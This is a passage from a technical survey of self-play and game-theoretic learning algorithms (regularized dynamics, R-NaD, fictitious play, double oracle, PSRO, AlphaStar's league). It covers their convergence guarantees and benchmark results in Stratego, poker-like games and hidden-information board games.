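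Sokota and colleagues prove convergence in general when $\eta\le\alpha/L^2$, where $L$ measures how strongly one player's choices affect the other's payoffs. Each update then divides a measure of distance to the resting point by at least $1+\alpha\eta$. The proof covers matrix games, and poker-like games if the players adjust a special representation of the whole strategy. Reinforcement learning normally updates the policy separately in each situation, and the evidence for that version is experimental but good. On small games, the algorithm did about as well as counterfactual regret minimization, the standard method for solving poker.

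### Weakening the pull or moving its target

A designer can't place the magnet at the equilibrium without already knowing where it is. If the magnet sits at $(1,0)$, the pair settles where the pull balances the rotation:

$$x=\frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2},\qquad y=-\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha^2}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, this point is 0.0995 away from the true equilibrium. The same bias appears in the fork game. With a uniform magnet and $\alpha=0.1$, the evader settles on running left with probability 0.495 instead of 0.545, so its exploitability is 0.02.

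Weakening the pull reduces the bias roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, but slows convergence. The best step size in $xy$ is $\eta=\alpha$, and each update then divides the squared distance to the resting point by $1+\alpha^2$. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 brings the resting point ten times closer to equilibrium, but the pair needs about 100 times as many updates to get closer to that point by the same factor. It makes sense to start with a strong pull and large steps, and to reduce both during training.

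Alternatively, the designer can keep the pull strong and, each time the pair settles, move the magnet to the resting point and train again. In $xy$, each round multiplies the magnet's distance from equilibrium by $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha=0.1$, three rounds reduce a distance of 1 to about 0.001. Even with a very strong pull of $\alpha=1$, the distance falls by 29% per round.

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, prove a general version. They change the learner's reward to

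$$r(a,b)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}+\alpha\log\frac{\pi'(b)}{\mu'(b)},$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the two players' policies and $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are their reference policies. A player pays for choosing an action more often than its reference policy does, and the other player receives the payment, so the game remains zero-sum. If $\pi_k$ is the pair of policies that solves the $k$th such game and serves as the reference for the next, then

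$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_k)\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{k-1})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k,\pi_{k-1}),$$

with each divergence summed over the two players. Every move of the reference therefore brings it closer to the equilibrium $\pi^*$, by at least as much as the size of the move. If the reference stops moving, the players are paying no penalty and have reached an equilibrium of the original game. In $xy$ the corresponding statement is an exact equality: the squared distance to equilibrium falls by the square of the distance moved. The method later became known as Regularized Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD.

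### What players can learn from their own payoffs

So far each player has known what all of its actions would earn against the opponent's current policy. A player that sees only the payoff of the action it took learns much more slowly. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that if players also can't see each other's actions or communicate, no algorithm can guarantee that the duality gap of their current policies after $T$ rounds falls faster than $T^{-1/4}$. Average policies can reach $T^{-1/2}$. After 10,000 rounds, these rates are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

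The proof uses a game with two actions per player, in which the probabilities that the learner loses are

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23-\varepsilon&\tfrac13+\varepsilon\\[2pt]\tfrac13&\tfrac23\end{pmatrix}.$$

The learner chooses the row and doesn't know whether $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number or its negative. Its equilibrium policy depends on the sign, and a wrong guess loses it an amount proportional to $|\varepsilon|$. The opponent's equilibrium policy is to choose each column half the time either way. If the opponent plays this policy, both rows lose half the time whatever $\varepsilon$ is, so the learner's results carry no information about $\varepsilon$.

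Suppose the opponent chooses the left column with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$. The two cases differ by $4\delta|\varepsilon|$ in how often the top row loses, so the learner needs roughly $1/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ rounds to tell them apart. If only the average policies have to converge, the opponent can keep $\delta$ large throughout, and $T$ rounds are enough to detect an $\varepsilon$ of about $T^{-1/2}$. If the current policies have to converge, $\delta$ must shrink along with the error that $\varepsilon$ causes. When $\delta$ and $|\varepsilon|$ are both about $f$, the learner needs about $1/f^4$ rounds, so $T$ rounds give an $f$ of about $T^{-1/4}$.

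In the fork game, the closer the pursuer is to equilibrium, the more runs the evader needs to detect the deviation. If the pursuer's probability is 0.1 away from equilibrium, the capture rates on the two branches differ by 0.11, and the evader needs about 160 runs down each branch before that difference is twice its standard error. If the probability is only 0.01 away, the evader needs about 16,000 runs down each branch.

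The $T^{-1/4}$ limit applies to the root mean square of the gap. The limit for the mean gap is $T^{-1/3}$, because the mean gives less weight to rare bad rounds, so the players can explore more. If the players can see each other's actions, they can estimate each entry of the payoff table separately, which restores the $T^{-1/2}$ rate.

Fiegel and colleagues also show that a fixed pull can reach the $T^{-1/4}$ rate. With a pull of strength $\tau$, noise leaves the policies about $1/(\tau\sqrt T)$ away from the resting point after $T$ rounds, and the resting point has a duality gap of up to about $\tau$. The two errors balance at $\tau=T^{-1/4}$. But the players have to know $T$ in advance, and the guarantee is good only near the end of training. Cai and colleagues point out that a guarantee for the last round alone is easy to get, since the players could run any low-regret algorithm for $T-1$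 rounds and then play their average policies in the last round.

*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtains a $T^{-1/4}$ convergence rate for players who choose from a continuous range of actions. This result isn't directly comparable, because each player sees the exact payoff of the two chosen strategies rather than one random outcome.

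### ARTD: convergence in games with many states

In a Markov game, the players also have to learn what later states are worth while both policies keep changing. If the value estimates change quickly, they keep altering the problem the players are solving, but if they change slowly, the players learn from outdated values. Adaptive Regularized TD Learning (ARTD), the algorithm behind Zhang's 2026 convergence result, deals with this by keeping two value estimates for each state. Temporal difference (TD) learning corrects a state's value using the reward and the estimated value of the next state.

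The slow estimate $w(s)$ defines the problem that the policies solve. It and the strength of the pull, $\tau$, stay fixed until play has visited every state at least once, a period that Zhang calls a cover. During a cover, each state therefore presents a fixed one-move game. When play goes from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, each player computes

$$Y=(1-\gamma)r+\gamma w(s'),$$

a noisy sample of the payoff in that game, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The player subtracts $w(s)$ and divides the result by the probability with which it chose its action. The division makes up for the fact that it rarely sees the results of unlikely actions.

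The player then updates its policy for $s$ using the same three parts as magnetic mirror descent: a payoff term, a pull and a limit on the step size. The pull comes from a log barrier, $-\sum_a\log\pi(a)$, which grows to infinity as any action's probability approaches zero. The barrier draws the policy towards uniform play and stops the division from producing enormous numbers. Giving every action a small minimum probability further guards against such numbers.

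The fast estimate $z(s)$ is a moving average of the samples:

$$z(s)\leftarrow(1-\kappa)z(s)+\kappa Y.$$

At the end of the cover, the slow estimate moves a little towards the fast one,

$$w\leftarrow w+\beta\operatorname{clip}(z-w,-\tau,\tau),$$

where "clip" cuts off any difference larger than $\tau$. The fast average can thus follow the current level of play, while no entry of $w$ ever moves by more than $\beta\tau$ at once. The policies learn at a speed between those of the two estimates, so they can keep up with the slow changes in the one-move games.

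Finally, the algorithm reduces $\tau$ by a small percentage, or by less if the largest difference between $z$ and $w$ exceeds $\tau$. The smaller reduction gives the values time to catch up before the pull weakens further.

The duality gap is at most proportional to $\tau$, apart from logarithmic factors. As $\tau$ gets small, the percentage by which $\tau$ falls per cover shrinks like $\tau^4$, so halving $\tau$ takes about 16 times as many covers, which gives the $t^{-1/4}$ rate. The previous best rate with the same information was $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ for any fixed $\nu>0$, from an algorithm that used a single value estimate for both jobs. Reducing the gap tenfold takes that algorithm more than a billion times as many rounds, compared with about 10,000 times as many for ARTD. A matrix game is a Markov game with one state, so the limit that Fiegel and colleagues proved for matrix games applies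 here too, and no algorithm with the same information can improve on the exponent.

The hitting-time assumption, which caps the average time from any state to any other at $L$ rounds, keeps covers short. Many games violate it. For example, if an evader's own moves determine its position in a chase, it can stand still and never reach any other position, so no finite $L$ exists. Random slips in movement could satisfy the assumption, but $L$ might be enormous, and the number of rounds needed to reach a given gap grows in proportion to $L+1$.

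The constants are also large. Zhang's bound is

$$(A+B)\left[\frac{L+1}{(1-\gamma)^{9}\,(t+1)}\right]^{1/4},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions, multiplied by logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant. With two actions each and $\gamma=0.9$, the expression shown here falls below 1 only after about $2.6\times10^{11}\times(L+1)$ rounds. The result is important as a statement about what independent learners can achieve, and is less useful for predicting training times.

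### Stratego

Stratego is the best large-scale test of regularized self-play. Each player secretly chooses one of more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements of 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it battles an enemy piece. Good play requires bluffing and a lot of randomness, and plain self-play tends to cycle in games that require these.

In 2022 DeepMind introduced DeepNash, which used the R-NaD algorithm to learn Stratego by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as the first program to reach human expert level at the game, which it did without searching ahead during training. DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash ranked in the all-time top three on Gravon, an online Stratego platform.

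That ranking probably overstated its strength. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out that most players had left Gravon by then and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they faced a program with a fixed strategy. These critics built a rival program, but DeepNash's record at the 2023 world championship supports them. It won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

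Their program, Ataraxos, weakens the pull during training, whereas R-NaD moves its target. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. The second is pulled toward a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. The first gets a bonus for randomness, which has a similar effect. Training starts with strong regularization and large updates and reduces both over time. When the pull weakened too slowly, the program's play remained underdeveloped. When it weakened too fast, the program improved rapidly at first, but then became too predictable to keep learning and was often easy to exploit.

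| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 processors for a week, plus 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

The cost of DeepNash is a rough estimate, because one of its developers gave the training time from memory. The difference in cost is far too large for this uncertainty to matter. Some of the difference comes from Ataraxos's fast simulator, but Ataraxos also needed only about 1/34 as many games as DeepNash.

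Ataraxos then played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated Stratego player in history. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness in one game and use it in the next. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

Ataraxos also searches before each move, so these results don't come from self-play training alone. It uses another network to guess the hidden pieces, plays out candidate moves, and makes one more magnetic mirror descent update for the current decision. A version without search gives a cleaner test of the trained policy. In Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per side, this version won 50-game series against three of the world's top four players. Its closest result was 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws against Niemeijer,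 who was ranked first.

Sokota and colleagues also tested what each penalty contributes to the search. On their Elo scale, the trained policy scored 2095 without search and 2218 with it. When they removed the penalty for moving away from the trained policy, the score fell to 1733, well below the score without search, because the search overfitted to quirks in the program's own play that other opponents did not share. Removing the magnet lowered the score only to 2174, a difference within the margin of error. At least for a single update, limiting how far the policy moves matters much more than pulling it toward the magnet.

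None of these matches measures exploitability. Stratego is too large to compute an exact best response, and a human can do only a limited search for a policy's weaknesses in 20 games.

Recent work also suggests that a strong policy may not need a special algorithm. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using plain policy-gradient self-play and rewards only for winning or losing. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Ordinary policy-gradient methods often already include a bonus for randomness and a limit on update size. More specialised algorithms did not outperform them in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison of 7,000 training runs.

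These systems still use averaging. Straka and colleagues consistently got stronger play from a moving average of the network's weights than from the latest weights. In Ataraxos, the averaged network played at least as well as the latest one, and its strength varied less between training runs.

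## Training against past and varied opponents

Regularized self-play changes how the players update their policies, but both still learn at the same time. A designer can instead fix the opponent's policy while the learner trains, so that the learner faces an ordinary decision problem. The turn-taking learners at the fork did this and still repeated themselves every four rounds, because each trained only against the opponent's latest policy. In fictitious play and double oracle, the opponent a learner trains against can include older policies as well.

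### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player stores every policy it has used. In round $t$ the learner finds a best response to the average of the opponent's stored policies,

$$x_t\in\arg\max_x V^{x,\bar y_{t-1}},\qquad \bar y_{t-1}=\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}y_k,$$

and adds it to its own store, while the opponent does the same. The output is the pair of averages. Robinson proved in 1951 that in zero-sum matrix games these averages approach equilibrium.

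Suppose the pursuer at the fork starts by guarding right and the evader by running left. The share of rounds in which the pursuer has guarded left rises to 0.75 by round 4, falls to 0.19 by round 16, rises to 0.5 by round 26 and falls to 0.27 by round 49. The players' averages circle the equilibrium, where this share is 0.364, much as gradient learners do. But each new policy moves the averages less than the one before, so the circles shrink and take longer to complete.

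This also limits how fast the learner's problem can change. For any policy $x$,

$$V^{x,\bar y_t}=\Big(1-\frac1t\Big)V^{x,\bar y_{t-1}}+\frac1t V^{x,y_t},$$

so in round 100 the value of a policy at the start of the game changes by at most 1% of the range of possible payoffs, however different the opponent's newest policy is.

In a game with several moves, as noted earlier, a correct average gives less weight in each state to policies that rarely reach it. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games*, give the rule. If the newest policy has weight $\alpha$ in the average, its weight in state $s$ is

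$$\lambda(s)=\frac{\alpha\,m_{\text{new}}(s)}{(1-\alpha)\,m_{\text{old}}(s)+\alpha\,m_{\text{new}}(s)},$$

where $m(s)$ is the probability that the player makes all the choices of its own that lead to $s$. Suppose an evader's first policy leads to a second fork 90% of the time and runs left there with probability 0.2, while its second policy leads there 10% of the time and always runs left. With equal weights overall, $\lambda$ is 0.1, so the average policy runs left at that fork with probability 0.28. A plain average of the two probabilities would give 0.6.

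Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, replaces the growing store with two networks per player. A Q-learning network learns a best response from a replay buffer of recent steps. A second network learns to imitate the Q-network's past moves, using a reservoir that holds a uniform random sample of them from all of training. Once the reservoir is full, the $n$th move enters with probability equal to the capacity divided by $n$ and replaces a randomly chosen stored move. In the default settings that Rudolph and colleagues list, the replay buffer holds 200,000 steps and the reservoir 2 million.

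Before each game, each player chooses its Q-network with probability 0.1 and its imitation network otherwise. Each Q-network therefore trains mostly against the opponent's average policy, and the occasional games it plays supply new moves for the reservoir. A best response that reaches a state more often contributes more examples there, which roughly reproduces the weights $\lambda(s)$. NFSP outputs the imitation network. The reservoir makes the opponent change slowly, though NFSP never freezes it completely.

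### Double oracle

Fictitious play gives every old policy the same weight, including early ones that were simply bad. Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a small game. Each player starts with a list of one policy, and every round has four steps:

1. Fill in a payoff table with one entry for each pair of listed policies.
2. Find an equilibrium of this small matrix game, which gives each player a mixture over its list.
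3. Find each player's best response, in the full game, to the other's mixture.
4. Stop if neither response improves on the mixtures by more than a chosen tolerance. Otherwise add both to the lists.

The output is the final pair of mixtures. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win earns 1 and a loss costs 1, both players can start from "always rock":

| Round | Policies on each list | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response | Its payoff |
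|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any move | 0 |

In round 2 the small game has no scissors, so paper never loses and the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper. Adding scissors in round 3 completes the cycle, and the only equilibrium is then the uniform mixture. Exploitability stays at its maximum of 1 until round 3, when it drops to 0, so stopping a round early would not have reduced it.

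Fictitious play from the same start improves steadily but never reaches an exact equilibrium. Its speed depends on how it chooses between equally good moves. If it switches to the new move, its exploitability after $n$ rounds is exactly $1/n$, or 0.01 after 100 rounds. If it keeps its current move until another is strictly better, each run of the same move lasts longer than the last, and the exploitability after 100 rounds is 0.08. As of 2024, nobody knew whether fictitious play is always reasonably fast. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, call this one of the oldest open problems in game theory.

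Lanctot and others introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the neural version of double oracle, in 2017. PSRO uses reinforcement learning to train a new network as each approximate best response, and it estimates the payoff table from simulated games. Rudolph and colleagues' tests used 1,000 games per entry by default. At that rate, growing each player's list from 40 policies to 41 adds 81 entries and requires 81,000 games before the next round of training can begin. PSRO also allows other ways of choosing the mixture. Equal weights turn it into a form of fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest policy brings back the turn-taking that cycled.

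| Method | What each player stores | What it trains against | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | All its past best responses | The opponent's average policy | The average policy |
| NFSP | Two networks, a replay buffer and a reservoir | Mostly the opponent's imitation network | The imitation network |
| Double oracle | A list of policies and a payoff table | The opponent's equilibrium mixture in the small game | The final mixture |
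| PSRO | A list of networks and an estimated payoff table | The opponent's current mixture of networks | The final mixture of networks |

### The price of a fixed opponent

While the learner trains against a frozen mixture, its rewards and transitions don't change, so the convergence proof for Q-learning applies again, provided the state includes everything relevant that the learner has seen. The state needs this history because the opponent draws one policy before the game and keeps it, and the learner can use what it has seen to work out which one.

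Suppose a chase has two forks, and the pursuer guards left at both in half of all games and right at both in the other half. An evader who sees where the pursuer stood at the first fork knows where it will stand at the second. The evader can then run the other way, which lowers the capture rate there to 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the branch, or 0.3 on average. If the pursuer chose its branch at random again at the second fork, the evader could not get the capture rate below 0.5. A learner without memory can't use what it saw at the first fork, so the response it finds would be well short of the best one. Zhang and Sandholm note that problems with this kind of hidden information are PSPACE-complete in general, so no efficient algorithm is known that solves all of them.

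The larger difficulty is repetition, since every round of double oracle requires solving two such problems. The number of rounds is finite because each round adds at least one new deterministic policy and a finite game has finitely many, but that many can still be enormous. Even a chase through 20 forks has more than a million fixed plans for which way to run.

Zhang and Sandholm built a game in which double oracle has to go through a large share of the possible strategies. Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the higher number scores 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one, and neither scores if the numbers are equal. The only equilibrium is for both to pick $n-1$.

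Let $M$ be the highest number on either player's list. The best response is never above $M+1$, because $M+1$ beats every listed number and scores double against $M$, while any higher number does not score double. The highest listed number therefore rises by at most one per round. If both players start from random numbers, the higher of the two is on average about two thirds of the way to $n$, so double oracle needs at least about $n/3$ rounds on average.

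The rules of this game are short even when $n$ is huge. If the players write their numbers in binary and reveal nothing until the end, a referee who reads one digit at a time only has to track which number is ahead and whether the lead could still be exactly one. The number of states needed for a game with $n=2^k$ numbers is therefore proportional to $k$. With $k=20$, double oracle takes about 350,000 rounds on a game with a few dozen states. Stopping early doesn't help, because the exploitability stays large until the lists reach the largest numbers.

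This version of the proof needs the bonus for winning by one. Without it, every higher number is an equally good response, and double oracle is slow only if it always picks the lowest. If it picked at random among the higher numbers, it would reach the top in fewer than 15 rounds on average with $k=20$. Zhang and Sandholm's exponential bound for zero-sum games written as trees, the usual form for poker, also requires unlucky choices between equally good options. They note that, in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough for strong play in games far too large to enumerate. The bound rules out a guarantee that the plain algorithm will be fast in every game, but it doesn't determine how many rounds it will need in a given game. Two modified versions, sequence-form and extensive-form double oracle, are guaranteed to need a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size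 of the game tree.

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described it in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). Many agents train at once in a "league", instead of one best response finishing before the next starts. Frozen copies of the agents are regularly added to the league as future opponents.

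The league has three kinds of agent. Main agents, one for each of the game's three races, are the intended product and have to do well against all opponents. Main exploiters train only against the main agents, to find their current weaknesses. League exploiters look for strategies that the whole league handles badly. An exploiter doesn't need to play well in general. If it finds a crude early attack that works, the league keeps a copy of the exploiter, and the main agents have to learn and retain the defence. Main exploiters then restart from a network trained on human games, so that they look for a new weakness instead of refining the old one.

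A main agent plays 35% of its games against current main agents and most of the rest against stored ones. Choosing stored opponents uniformly, as fictitious play does, would waste most games on old agents that it always beats. The league instead chooses opponent $B$ for agent $A$ with probability proportional to a function of $A$'s estimated chance of winning, $w$. One choice is $(1-w)^p$, where a larger $p$ puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Another is $w(1-w)$, which favours evenly matched ones. With three stored opponents and $p=2$, the two rules give:

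| Agent's chance of winning | Share of games with $(1-w)^2$ | Share of games with $w(1-w)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 32% |

Main agents use the rule that favours hard opponents because they must have no weaknesses left. An exploiter learns little when it almost always loses, so the even-match rule suits it better while it is weak.

AlphaStar reached the game's Grandmaster rank with all three races and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. The league doesn't fully explain this result, because the agents began by imitating human games and kept using human data during training. A high rank also doesn't measure exploitability, and neither did the Stratego matches. The league has no convergence proof. It borrows from both older algorithms. Rudolph and colleagues list it among the variants of fictitious play, while Zhang and Sandholm cite it as a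 success for the neural form of double oracle.

### Self-play from recorded games

All these methods need a simulator in which a new policy can play a stored one. Chen and colleagues adapted fictitious play to cases where the designer has only a fixed set of recorded games. They first estimate the policy of the recorded opponent. To imitate a different opponent, they then give each recorded step the weight

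$$w=\frac{\text{probability that the new opponent makes all its recorded moves so far}}{\text{probability that the recorded opponent makes them}}.$$

The correction for replay buffers described earlier uses the same kind of ratio, but here the ratios multiply over a game. If the new pursuer guards left three times as often as the recorded one, a game with five left guards in a row has a weight of 3⁵, or 243. Multiplying the training loss by weights this large would make learning very unstable, so Chen and colleagues use the weights to decide how often to sample each step.

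In each round, the algorithm reweights the data to represent the opponent's current average policy, trains a best response on the reweighted data, and updates the average. It keeps the trained policies and draws one at random before each game.

Suppose the recorded players in a rock-paper-scissors dataset chose rock 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each. A program that imitates them loses 0.4 per game on average to an opponent who always plays paper. A single-agent learner that maximises its reward on the data always plays paper, so it loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors. Self-play with reweighted data can move towards playing each move a third of the time, although nobody in the data played that way.

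Reweighting can't supply outcomes that are missing from the data. In a second example, one player has an extra move that works like rock, but the data show it only against scissors, where it wins. An ordinary learner estimates that the move always wins and plays it every time, so an opponent can win every game with paper. Chen and colleagues therefore train each best response with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. On recorded games of Leduc poker, versions with this or another conservative method ended up much less exploitable than one with standard deep Q-learning.

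They also tested the method on a robot arm that defends three baskets against a human thrower. The data came from 50 games in which an expert operated the arm and 150 in which it moved at random. Ten people then made 20 throws at each basket.

| Training method | Blocked at the worst basket | Blocked on average |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all games | 35% | 43% |
| Imitation of successful blocks | 45% | 53% |
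| Conservative Q-learning alone | 40% | 68% |
| Offline fictitious self-play | 75% | 82% |

Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of self-play most directly because both use the same learning algorithm. Their averages correspond to 41 and 49 blocks out of 60, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. The gap at the worst basket is larger but depends on only 20 throws per method. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the other methods were fitted to the average thrower in the data. That doesn't quite match the results, because conservative Q-learning did best at the middle basket, which got only 11% of the recorded throws, and worst at a basket that got 29%.

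### Seven algorithms on five games

Most papers on NFSP, PSRO and their successors justified the added complexity by arguing that ordinary self-play fails in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had used badly tuned self-play. Those tests had mostly measured exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc, or relied on matches between programs, which can mislead when strategies beat one another in a cycle.

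They wrote software that computes exact exploitability, usually within 90 seconds, for five games with between 6 million and 27 million distinct decision situations. One is Liar's Dice, in which players bluff about hidden dice, here two five-sided dice each. The other four are nine-cell versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In these versions, players can't see their opponent's moves. A player who picks an occupied cell tries again in the standard versions but loses the turn in the "abrupt" ones.

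The comparison covered seven algorithms. NFSP represented fictitious play and PSRO represented double oracle. ESCHER is a neural relative of counterfactual regret minimization, and R-NaD is the method behind DeepNash. The other three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods trained by self-play: PPO, PPG and a neural version of magnetic mirror descent. All seven used networks of the same size.

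For each algorithm in each game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings, with three random seeds per combination. They then reran the five best combinations with ten new seeds, so that a lucky first run couldn't decide the result. The 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs, each of 10 million steps, took more than 345,000 processor hours.

None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the policy-gradient methods in any game. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive everywhere, and PSRO nearly everywhere. The paper plots its main exploitability results but prints some figures, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. In abrupt Dark Hex, the best tenth of PSRO's 50 settings reached about 0.75 or lower, and at least half finished at 1. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the best tenth reached about 0.79. In a separate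 check of the code, magnetic mirror descent had an estimated exploitability of about 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex and 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe.

PSRO sometimes found an equilibrium in standard Dark Hex. In that game, the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so a single good best response is enough. In the other games, PSRO has to build a mixed strategy from many policies.

Matches between the trained policies had similar results. The table shows PPO's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as $-1$, with each side moving first in half the games.

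| Game | PPO against NFSP | PPO against ESCHER | PPO against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

A result of 0.28 means winning 64% of games if there are no draws. The three policy-gradient methods stayed within 0.03 of one another. NFSP beat PSRO by 0.21 to 0.46 in every game, so a slowly moving average worked better here than a series of separately trained responses.

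This is probably partly because fictitious play and double oracle need more rounds than the budget allowed. Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play with exact best responses and no neural networks. After 512 rounds, its exploitability was still 0.19 in abrupt Dark Hex and 0.29 in abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, while a version of counterfactual regret minimization was at or below about 0.001 in both. The appendix with these figures defines exploitability as the full duality gap, so they may be twice as large as they would be on the main scale. Spreading 10 million steps over 512 rounds would leave about 20,000 steps per round to train both players' responses. Training each response for longer didn't help PSRO either. When Rudolph and colleagues raised the range from 125–8,000 games per response to 2,500–160,000, the best tenth of settings did worse in all four board games, presumably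 because fewer rounds fitted into the budget.

The comparison also suggests why ordinary self-play had looked weak before. Rudolph and colleagues got the best average results from policy-gradient methods when the coefficient on the bonus for randomness was between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. A researcher who ran PPO with standard settings as a baseline would have used far too small a bonus for games that require bluffing.

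Given that finding, the comparison may have favored the policy-gradient methods, because their search started from a coefficient of 0.05, taken from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent, while the rival methods mostly started from the defaults in published code. Sokota led that earlier work and also co-wrote the comparison. Rudolph and colleagues published every run and their software so that others could look for better settings. They also note that four of the five games are much alike, with pieces placed on a small board and no element of chance, and that they tested only the original forms of NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. Their preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps, so longer training might change the ranking.

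A further objection is that PSRO and NFSP had trained their best responses with deep Q-learning, which might be weaker than PPO. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave both methods PPO instead and matched the training budgets where they could. The two methods still often converged more slowly than NashPG, which combines PPO with a moving reference policy like R-NaD's. NashPG also beat both on average in two-player Texas hold'em, Battleship and a larger version of Liar's Dice. These results come from NashPG's developers, but they agree with the larger comparison.

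R-NaD's poor results in large games seem to come from its update rule rather than its moving reference policy. When Yu and colleagues kept the moving reference but replaced the update rule with PPO, R-NaD did worse in the smallest games but much better in the larger ones, where it came close to NashPG. No similar fix has yet been shown for PSRO, because neither comparison included extensive-form double oracle, which has a polynomial guarantee, or self-play PSRO, which adds randomised policies to the list.

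## What can be guaranteed against an opponent who keeps adapting

A learner can't hold an outside opponent's policy fixed during training, though a designer can do this in self-play. The learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and before every episode the opponent may change its policy in response to all earlier play. The usual performance measure is regret, but some kinds of regret are impossible to keep small.

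Low regret is fairly easy to guarantee in one-move games. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among a few actions and sees only the payoff of the action it took. The best bandit algorithms keep external regret to about $\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds whatever the opponent does, so average regret goes to zero as $K$ grows. Guarantees are harder to get when an episode has several steps.

### A combination lock

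Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, studied a learner that sees states and rewards but not the opponent's actions. They proved that in the worst case its external regret is at least of order

$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H K},\,K\}.$$

The proof uses a game that works like a combination lock. Each episode passes through $H$ stages, and each stage has two rooms, numbered 0 and 1, one live and one dead. The learner sees its room's number but not whether the room is live. Every room has two doors. In a live room, one door leads to the next live room and the other to the next dead room. In a dead room, both doors lead to the next dead room. The learner gets the higher reward only if it finishes in a live room.

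A secret string of $H$ bits determines the right doors. At each stage, the right door has the same number as the room if the stage's bit is 0, and the other number if it is 1. The opponent never changes this string, but before each episode it tosses a coin for every stage to decide which room is live. The learner is therefore equally likely to see room 0 or room 1 next, whether its last choice was right or wrong. Because the rooms give no information about the string and the final reward depends on getting every bit right, the learner has to search among $2^H$ strings.

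External regret compares the learner with a fixed policy that follows the string and so opens the lock in every episode. With $H=20$, regret grows in proportion to $K$ for about the first million episodes, and bringing average regret down to 0.01 takes about ten billion episodes, ignoring constants. A learner can achieve the $\sqrt K$ rate by treating each deterministic policy as one action in a bandit problem, but the number of policies is also exponential.

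This particular lock works only if the learner can't see the opponent's actions. The opponent needs only four actions at each stage: leave the doors as they are, swap them, send the learner to room 0 regardless, or send it to room 1 regardless. It uses the last two only when the learner is in a dead room. A learner that saw these actions would know where it had gone wrong, and could work out the string one bit at a time in about $H$ failed episodes.

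### What the opponent can reveal

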